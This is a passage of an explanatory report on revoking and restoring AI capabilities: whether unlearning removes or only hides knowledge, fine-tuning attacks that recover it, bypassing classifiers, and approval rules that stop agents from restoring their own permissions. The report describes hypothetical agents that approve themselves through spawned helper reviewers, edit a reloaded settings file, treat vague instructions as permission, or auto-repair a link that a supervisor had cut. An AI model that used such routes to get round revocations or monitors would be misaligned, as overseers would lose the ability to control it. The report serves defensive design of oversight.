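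Marosi and Antal conclude that leaving out data delays a model in gaining an ability, and that the missing ability becomes easier to add as models improve. They note that O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on 300 million tokens, only 0.055% of the amount used in pretraining and far less than the 13% in the Rust test. A model that resists a small amount of retraining may not resist a larger amount.

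*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a full recovery in a model that learns from protein sequences instead of text. A model with 3 billion parameters, pretrained on filtered data, ranked the properties of viral proteins less accurately than one pretrained on unfiltered data. After the first model was trained on the withheld data, there was no measurable gap between the two.

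### Removed or only hidden

Researchers disagree about whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that existing methods mostly affect the last stage of the model, which turns its internal state into words, while the earlier stages keep the knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes earlier work that similarly concluded that unlearning, like safety training, mainly obscures knowledge.

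*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classifies some unlearning methods as erasure. It defines knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or other trigger can bring it out without a change to the weights, and as concealed otherwise. After unlearning, the paper's measure of knowledge in a model's internal state fell to the level for facts the model had never known. However, according to the paper, light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back.

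Part of this disagreement is about what "erased" should mean. A definition based on prompts is reasonable when customers can only send prompts, but it doesn't help much with published weights, because the people who download them can also train them.

Prompts can still reveal some cases where knowledge has been hidden rather than removed. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* that many unlearning methods teach a model wrong or irrelevant answers, which adds knowledge instead of removing it. They test for this with multiple-choice questions. A model that has lost a fact should give each option about the same probability, while a model that has learned a false answer will favour some options over others.

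Reading a model's internal state can reveal more, but a negative result shows only that one method found nothing. If an ability returns after retraining on unrelated material, that is stronger evidence that the weights still held it, because the material couldn't have taught it. In one experiment the survey describes, fine-tuning on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU, a widely used method, had seemed to remove.

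Marosi and Antal ran a similar test with a control group. They removed the skill of responding to check from some chess models and compared them with models that had never learned it from examples. They then continued training both groups without teaching them how to respond to check. Within 12 steps, the models whose skill had been removed by one common method were giving 81–91% of the relevant probability to legal escapes rather than moves that left the king in danger. The share changed by less than three percentage points in the models that had never learned the skill, so the other models must have kept much of it.

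Fast relearning alone is weaker evidence, since a model that never learned a subject may also pick it up quickly. A useful test compares an unlearned model with an untaught one that starts from the same level. In the chess tests, untaught models needed 5 to 20 times as much data as unlearned ones to reach the target. The result was less clear for a grammatical skill in models with 300 million parameters, where the ratio ranged from 0.8 to 2.7. In those models, the removal methods had not reduced the skill to the untaught level.

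*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) also provides indirect evidence that unlearned models keep traces of the removed skill. Its method trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one. The new model is much harder to retrain in the removed skill than the unlearned model is. If the unlearned model had kept no trace of that skill, replacing its weights should have made little difference. The method takes much more compute than unlearning because it trains a model from scratch.

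These results suggest that most current unlearning hides at least part of the knowledge rather than removing it. A developer could test its own model by retraining it on unrelated text and then on a little relevant text, comparing it at each stage with a model that was never taught the knowledge. But few developers will have such a version of a large model, and training one just for the test would be expensive.

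### Knowledge supplied in a document

A model that lacks a fact may still be able to use it when someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested their filtered models with and without the relevant abstract. The models did well when given the abstract, because filtering had removed facts about one subject but not the general ability to read.

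Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstract with each question.

Whether this restores a revoked ability depends on where the knowledge is. The model's weights still don't contain the fact, so the model can't use it once the document is gone. Access to the document is a permission, which a database or search tool can refuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give a filtered model access to a sensitive database only when it works for trusted users. If the provider later revoked a user's access, the model would lose the knowledge for that user's future requests without retraining.

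The arrangement works only if the document stays accessible solely through the database. An agent that copies a passage into its notes can use it after the database has cut off access, and restoring a checkpoint of those notes can bring the passage back later. If the document is freely available online, the database cannot control access to it. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person could then also find and read it without the model, so the model may add less to the danger.

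### Published weights and older copies

A developer can't withdraw a model's weights once it has published them. It can delete its own download page, but copies remain on other people's computers and work without contacting the developer. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's statement that nobody can roll back every copy after publication. A licence may make further use unlawful, but it doesn't stop the software from running.

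Publishing a corrected version of a model doesn't stop people from using an ability in weights that have already been released, because nobody has to install the new version. Suppose the developer releases a model's weights in March, learns in June that the model can write dangerous material, and releases a version in July with that ability unlearned. Someone who wants the ability can still run the March version, which takes no training data and no more technical skill than running any other model.

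The difficulty of retraining is therefore only one part of the cost of restoring an ability. If R is the cost of retraining the restricted model, O the cost of obtaining an older copy, and A the cost of obtaining a different model with the same ability, then the cost of getting the ability back is

C = min(R, O, A).

"Min" means the smallest of the three. A better unlearning method raises R, but if the March version is free to download, O is close to zero and C hardly changes. Leaving data out of pretraining protects best if the developer does it before the first release and no comparable model has the ability.

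O'Brien and colleagues published the unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones so that researchers could compare them. Anyone who wanted the missing knowledge could download the unfiltered model instead of retraining a filtered one on 300 million tokens. The risk is small here, because the knowledge is a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and the models are weaker than others already available. A developer that filtered a powerful model for safety would have to keep its unfiltered version private, or not make one.

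### Models served only through an interface

If the provider never releases the weights, customers have to send every request to its computers. The provider can then treat the use of an ability much like a permission. It can check requests and answers, refuse some customers, or replace the model for everyone at once. Customers can't run an older version after the provider has taken it down.

The ability may still be present behind the interface, so this protection depends on how well the checks work. Providers use classifiers, separate programs that look for prohibited content in requests, answers or the model's internal activity. Rathi and Radford note that people have found ways to bypass even these with few resources. A customer who does so obtains a prohibited answer but not the weights, and the provider can still improve the classifier or close the account.

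Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the interface. This can undo unlearning even though the customer never holds the weights, so the provider has to check the training requests and test the resulting model. If the weights were stolen or leaked, the effect would be the same as if they had been published.

Che and colleagues found that tampering tests are useful even when outsiders can't tamper with a model, because the provider can fine-tune it to estimate what undiscovered prompts might bring out. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt for 64 of their 65 test models. The same was true for 60 of the 65 when the comparison used separate prompts that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private from most of the research team. The estimate is usually conservative, but the exceptions show that it is not a guaranteed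 upper limit.

The provider's own staff can still restore the ability by accident. Suppose the provider replaces the model behind the payments agent with an unlearned version, and customers then report errors. An engineer who follows the usual procedure will switch back to the previous version, which can still write fake invoices. To prevent this, the provider could delete the old weights, but it would lose its quickest way to fix such errors. Alternatively, it could require a separate approval before anyone can put the old weights back into service.

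## Who may authorise a restoration

Requiring a separate approval before old weights return to service helps only if the wrong people can't give it. If engineers could approve their own requests, or reuse last month's approval, the requirement would barely slow them down. The same applies to restoring the payments agent's right to pay, which the administrator revoked at noon and the company may want to restore on Friday. That restoration is authorised if it meets four conditions.

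| Condition | An approval that fails it |
|---|---|
| The approver is entitled to restore the capability | A sales manager approves the agent's right to pay |
| The approver is independent of the agent | A helper that the agent started approves the agent's request |
| The approval covers this exact change | The administrator approves a limit of 50 units, and the gateway restores the old limit of 100 |
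| Nobody has used the approval before | The agent resubmits the approval that ended its last suspension |

The gateway refuses a restoration if any of the four conditions is not met. Zhu and Wang's rule for activating a new version of an agent has close equivalents of all four: a decision by an authority outside the agent, a certificate from an independent party, a description of the exact change, and identifiers that work only once. The gateway also needs a record of used approvals that survives a rollback, because otherwise it may accept a used approval again.

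The company, not the software, has to decide who may restore payments. The gateway can then look up each approver in a list. Whoever can edit the list can become an approver, so Saltzer and Schroeder's chain of questions applies here too. The gateway should check the list both when the approver signs and when it restores payments. Otherwise an administrator dismissed on Thursday could leave behind a signed approval that takes effect on Friday.

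### Several approvers under one controller

Suppose the payments agent starts three reviewer programs under different names, and all three approve its return to work. The record shows three approvals, but the agent controls every one of them. Zhu and Wang call this self-certification. Their ledger prevents it by looking up each name in a fixed registry that gives its "control root", the party that ultimately controls it. If r(x) is the control root of x, a certificate from c for a version proposed by p counts only if

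r(c) ≠ r(p).

The three reviewers share the agent's control root, so their approvals do not count. Approvals from aliases, copies and descendants of the agent do not count either. If the company requires two independent approvers, two staff accounts that one administrator controls count as only one.

Zhu and Wang prove, under the assumptions described earlier, that records that an agent produces or controls are never enough on their own to activate it. The result depends heavily on the registry. If someone lists one of the agent's helpers as an outside party, the ledger will accept that helper's certificate. The prototype also doesn't examine the evidence behind a certificate. It stores a digital fingerprint of the evidence with the decision "approve", so an independent but careless reviewer can still let a faulty version through.

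### Approval tied to exact bytes

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon for running agents that write their own tools. The system uses Lean, a programming language in which developers can also prove properties of their code. A person writes the first agent's grant. That agent can pass some or all of its rights to helpers, but it can never add to its own. If a helper's requested grant exceeds its parent's, L3M refuses the request instead of trimming it.

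The proof that no agent grants rights to itself covers the records that agents can write, but doesn't limit what a person may grant later. It also assumes that nobody has given the agent a right called "wild", which includes an unrestricted command line. An agent with that right could edit its own grant, and a review step would be the only obstacle.

The reviewer in that step is a language model, by default a smaller one than the agent's. If the developer hasn't set up a smaller model, the agent's own model does the review and may well make the same mistake again. Eisenach and colleagues treat the review as an extra precaution and rely on the grants to limit what the agent can do.

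L3M's handling of build instructions is a good model for approving an exact change. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program, but L3M won't run the file until a person has read and "blessed" it, and every edit requires a new blessing. The blessing is a hash of the file, the files it includes and the scripts it calls, and L3M stores it where no agent can write.

An administrator could approve a restoration in the same way. The approval would carry a hash of the text on the administrator's screen, such as "pay suppliers, at most 50 units in total, until 5 p.m. on Friday". If anyone changed 50 to 500, the hash would no longer match. A matching hash shows that the text has not changed, but not that the administrator understood it.

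A blessing can be used many times, which is sensible for a program that developers build every day. An approval to restore a permission also needs its own serial number, or the same text could restore the permission after every later revocation. Each of Zhu and Wang's approvals has a serial number and works only once. It also includes a description that fixes eight properties of the new version, including its code, choice of model and enforcement settings. When one version replaces another, the approval also names the current state of the ledger. If that state changes before the handover, the approval is out of date and someone has to request a new one.

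### The smallest group that can lift a restriction

Approval rules describe how a restoration should happen, but a company also needs to know who could cause one by any means. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes a method for finding out. The analyst picks one concrete action, in this case changing the agent's entry at the gateway from "revoked" to "active", and lists every route to it, including the official procedure, software updates, account recovery and emergency overrides.

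For each route w, let Req(w) be the set of independently controlled parties whose cooperation the route needs. The smallest groups that can lift the restriction are

min { Req(w) : w is a possible route },

where "min" means deleting every set that contains a smaller set on the list.

Suppose the company has two administrators, Ana and Ben, and its policy requires both to approve before the agent can pay again. The agent may only request their approval. Reviewers then find two more ways to restore the agent's ability to pay.

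| Route | Parties it needs | Smallest groups so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben both approve | {Ana, Ben} | {Ana, Ben} |
| Ana resets Ben's password and approves in his name | {Ana} | {Ana} |
| The agent edits a settings file that the gateway reloads every night | {agent} | {Ana}, {agent} |

With the second route, {Ana, Ben} is no longer a smallest group, because Ana can lift the restriction alone. The policy still requires two people, and the log would still show two approvals. With the third route, the agent needs neither of them. The company can move the settings file out of the agent's reach and require someone other than Ana to approve a reset of Ben's password. If Ana could persuade that person, the smallest group would be the two of them, which is no worse than the policy intended.

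Wu, Wang and Zhang applied the method to a protocol from their own company, Havenlon. The ordinary route needs five independent parties, but a route that replaces a certificate needs only three. They worked from the protocol's source material and did not determine whether a deployed system would have further routes.

The method can't find a route that the analyst has missed. The answer also depends on which threat the company is worried about, because two parties count as separate only if that threat doesn't affect both. Ana and Ben are two parties if the danger is a stolen password, but arguably one if the danger is a manager who can give orders to both. Control of the official record needs a separate check, because if Ana can both restore the permission and edit the log, others may never learn that she restored it.

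### An ordinary instruction taken as permission

At two o'clock on the day of the revocation, Ana writes to the payments agent, "Please make sure the printer's invoice gets paid today." She has the authority to restore the agent's right to pay, she is independent of the agent, and her message is new. The agent could reasonably conclude that it is allowed to make payments again.

Ana's message still fails the third condition because it doesn't mention the revocation. She may have forgotten about it, or may expect the agent to pass the invoice to a colleague who can pay by hand. Her message would have been enough before noon, when the agent had the permission and needed only a task, but sending it after noon doesn't change what the agent is allowed to do.

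A broader instruction is harder to interpret. If Ana writes "do whatever is needed to get this paid", she may mean to include restoring the permission. But an agent that acted on that reading would be deciding how far its own authority extends, when it has also been told to complete the payment.

It is safer to keep this decision away from the agent. The agent can ask for the permission back, and the gateway can then send Ana the exact change over a channel that the agent doesn't control. If she confirms it, the company has a clear record of her decision. If the agent instead claims that Ana has already agreed, the gateway should ignore the claim. L3M applies the same principle to text in general. A line in a project file saying that the agent may publish code to the main branch can lead the model to try, but the attempt fails unless the agent's grant allows it.

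If a company requires separate confirmation for every trivial change, its approvers will take less care over the important ones, because people who receive many requests tend to approve them without reading closely. Restorations should be rare enough for this to be manageable. If they aren't, the company is probably revoking permissions too readily or giving its agents the wrong ones to begin with.

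### Permanent removal or temporary suspension

A company could avoid many of these problems by making every revocation permanent, because there would be no recovery route for anyone to steal, misuse or be talked into using. In L3M, retiring an agent deletes its grant, and nothing can run as that agent again. L3M keeps the agent's log until someone deletes it, so the company can still find out what went wrong.

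Some revocations are mistakes. A monitor may raise a false alarm, or an administrator may pick the wrong agent from a list. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. Staff may hesitate to stop an agent if they know they can't undo the decision, so a permanent switch could be less safe than a reversible one.

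*From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) argues that stopping a system takes less evidence than restarting it, and that different parties should therefore hold the right to restrict and the right to restore. A restriction authorised in advance and limited to a specified risk would take effect immediately and be reviewed later. Restoration would require new evidence and independent approval. At the payments company, anyone in finance might be able to suspend the agent, but only Ana and Ben together could restore it.

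This division lets a nervous or malicious employee stop the company's automated payments, so the power to suspend should cover only the agent in question. As with a gateway that fails closed, this risk is easier to accept for payments than for an agent that can't safely stop, such as one that helps run a power station.

Automatic repair is a less obvious risk to a suspension. In Han and Boyle's example, a group of agents plans deliveries and sends out vehicles, and a supervisor cuts a communication link to stop deliveries to one region. A repair agent detects only a broken link and replaces it. It has done its job correctly, but it has also lifted the restriction, and the deliveries resume. Han and Boyle suggest that repair agents should only propose such changes, and that a process the agents can't modify should approve them.

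Han and Boyle also propose tests for a legitimate restart. Useful service must return, the risk of the prohibited effect must stay below a fixed ceiling, and the next attempt to stop the system must still work. When the region reopens, the agents can reuse what they know about its roads but not approvals from before the closure. If no restart passes, Han and Boyle accept permanent removal. Their paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows how well these tests would work in a large system.

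A company can combine the two approaches by permanently cancelling the old grant and issuing a new one later, as the gateway does with epochs. The power to issue new grants is still a recovery route and needs the same four conditions.

### Emergency access and joint approval

Requiring two people to approve a restoration makes it harder to misuse but easier to block by accident. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling any one administrator's account, each administrator is out of reach 10% of the time, and all of these events are independent.

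| Who must approve | Chance that an attacker can restore the permission | Chance that the company can't |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator | 1% | 10% |
| Both of two administrators | 0.01% | 19% |
| Any two of three administrators | 0.03% | 2.8% |

Adding a third administrator while still requiring only two approvals keeps nearly all the protection and makes delays much rarer. The calculation fails if the accounts aren't independent. For example, if one help desk can reset all three passwords, an attacker who controls it can restore the permission.

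Companies often also keep an emergency account for when the usual approvers can't be reached. It is best justified when waiting would do serious harm, for example when a supplier will stop delivering medicine to a hospital unless it is paid tonight. But whoever holds the account then becomes one of the smallest groups that can lift the restriction, and an attacker will look for that account first.

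In many emergencies the company needs the service rather than the agent, so the account could let a member of staff make the hospital payment directly and leave the agent suspended. If the agent is indispensable, the account should restore only the permission needed for the task, for a few hours, and notify every administrator immediately. In sessions with no person present, L3M by default refuses a risky action if the agent and its reviewer can't agree on it. An operator can set it to approve such actions in advance, but that means approving actions nobody has seen yet.

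### Legal and technical revocation

A technical revocation determines what the payment service will accept, while a legal revocation determines whether the agent has authority to act for the company. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can show that a system authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the authority was entitled to.

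The gateway's record can therefore differ from what the company has legally authorised. If an engineer without authority switches the agent's permission back on, the gateway will make payments that the company never authorised, and the company may still have to honour them if the supplier acted in good faith. If the directors formally decide to let the agent pay again, it still can't do so until someone changes the gateway's record.

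Under the common law, a company can often ratify an agent's unauthorised payment, which means adopting it afterwards as if it had been authorised. Ratifying one payment doesn't by itself give the agent a right to make another, so an administrator shouldn't treat ratification as a reason to restore the agent's permission to make payments.

*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions make this kind of harm foreseeable. On this view, a responsible director couldn't approve the use of such an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority. The argument seems to apply at least as strongly to a director who lets a suspended agent resume without finding out why someone stopped it.

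### Orders to stop and decisions to restart

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917, would require certain companies with the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical means to shut those systems down. The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, the California Democrat who introduced it with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January, when it would otherwise lapse and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

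The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents, except those during structured testing, to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order them to slow down or shut down a system, and defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

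Broadband Breakfast describes these powers to stop a system but no procedure for restarting it. A statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office similarly covers containment, shutdown and emergency orders. Such summaries often leave out detail, so the bill may still have a rule on restarting. IT Brew also mentions a Senate bill, announced in September, that proposes an "emergency button" for shutting AI systems down. As with OpenAI's Control Room, the public accounts of both bills focus on stopping a system.

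If a company under an order could resume as soon as it judged the fault fixed, it would be approving its own restoration. Letting only the department lift the order would make the approver independent, but customers might wait weeks for officials to examine a system that the company understands far better. In one workable arrangement, the company would submit evidence that it has fixed the fault, an outside examiner would check the evidence, and the department would approve the restart of only the corrected version.

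IT Brew asks whether the software supplier or the customer's head of IT should control the switch when AI is part of a business program. Both could reasonably have the right to stop the agent, but if the supplier stopped it because of a dangerous fault, the customer shouldn't be able to turn it back on alone.
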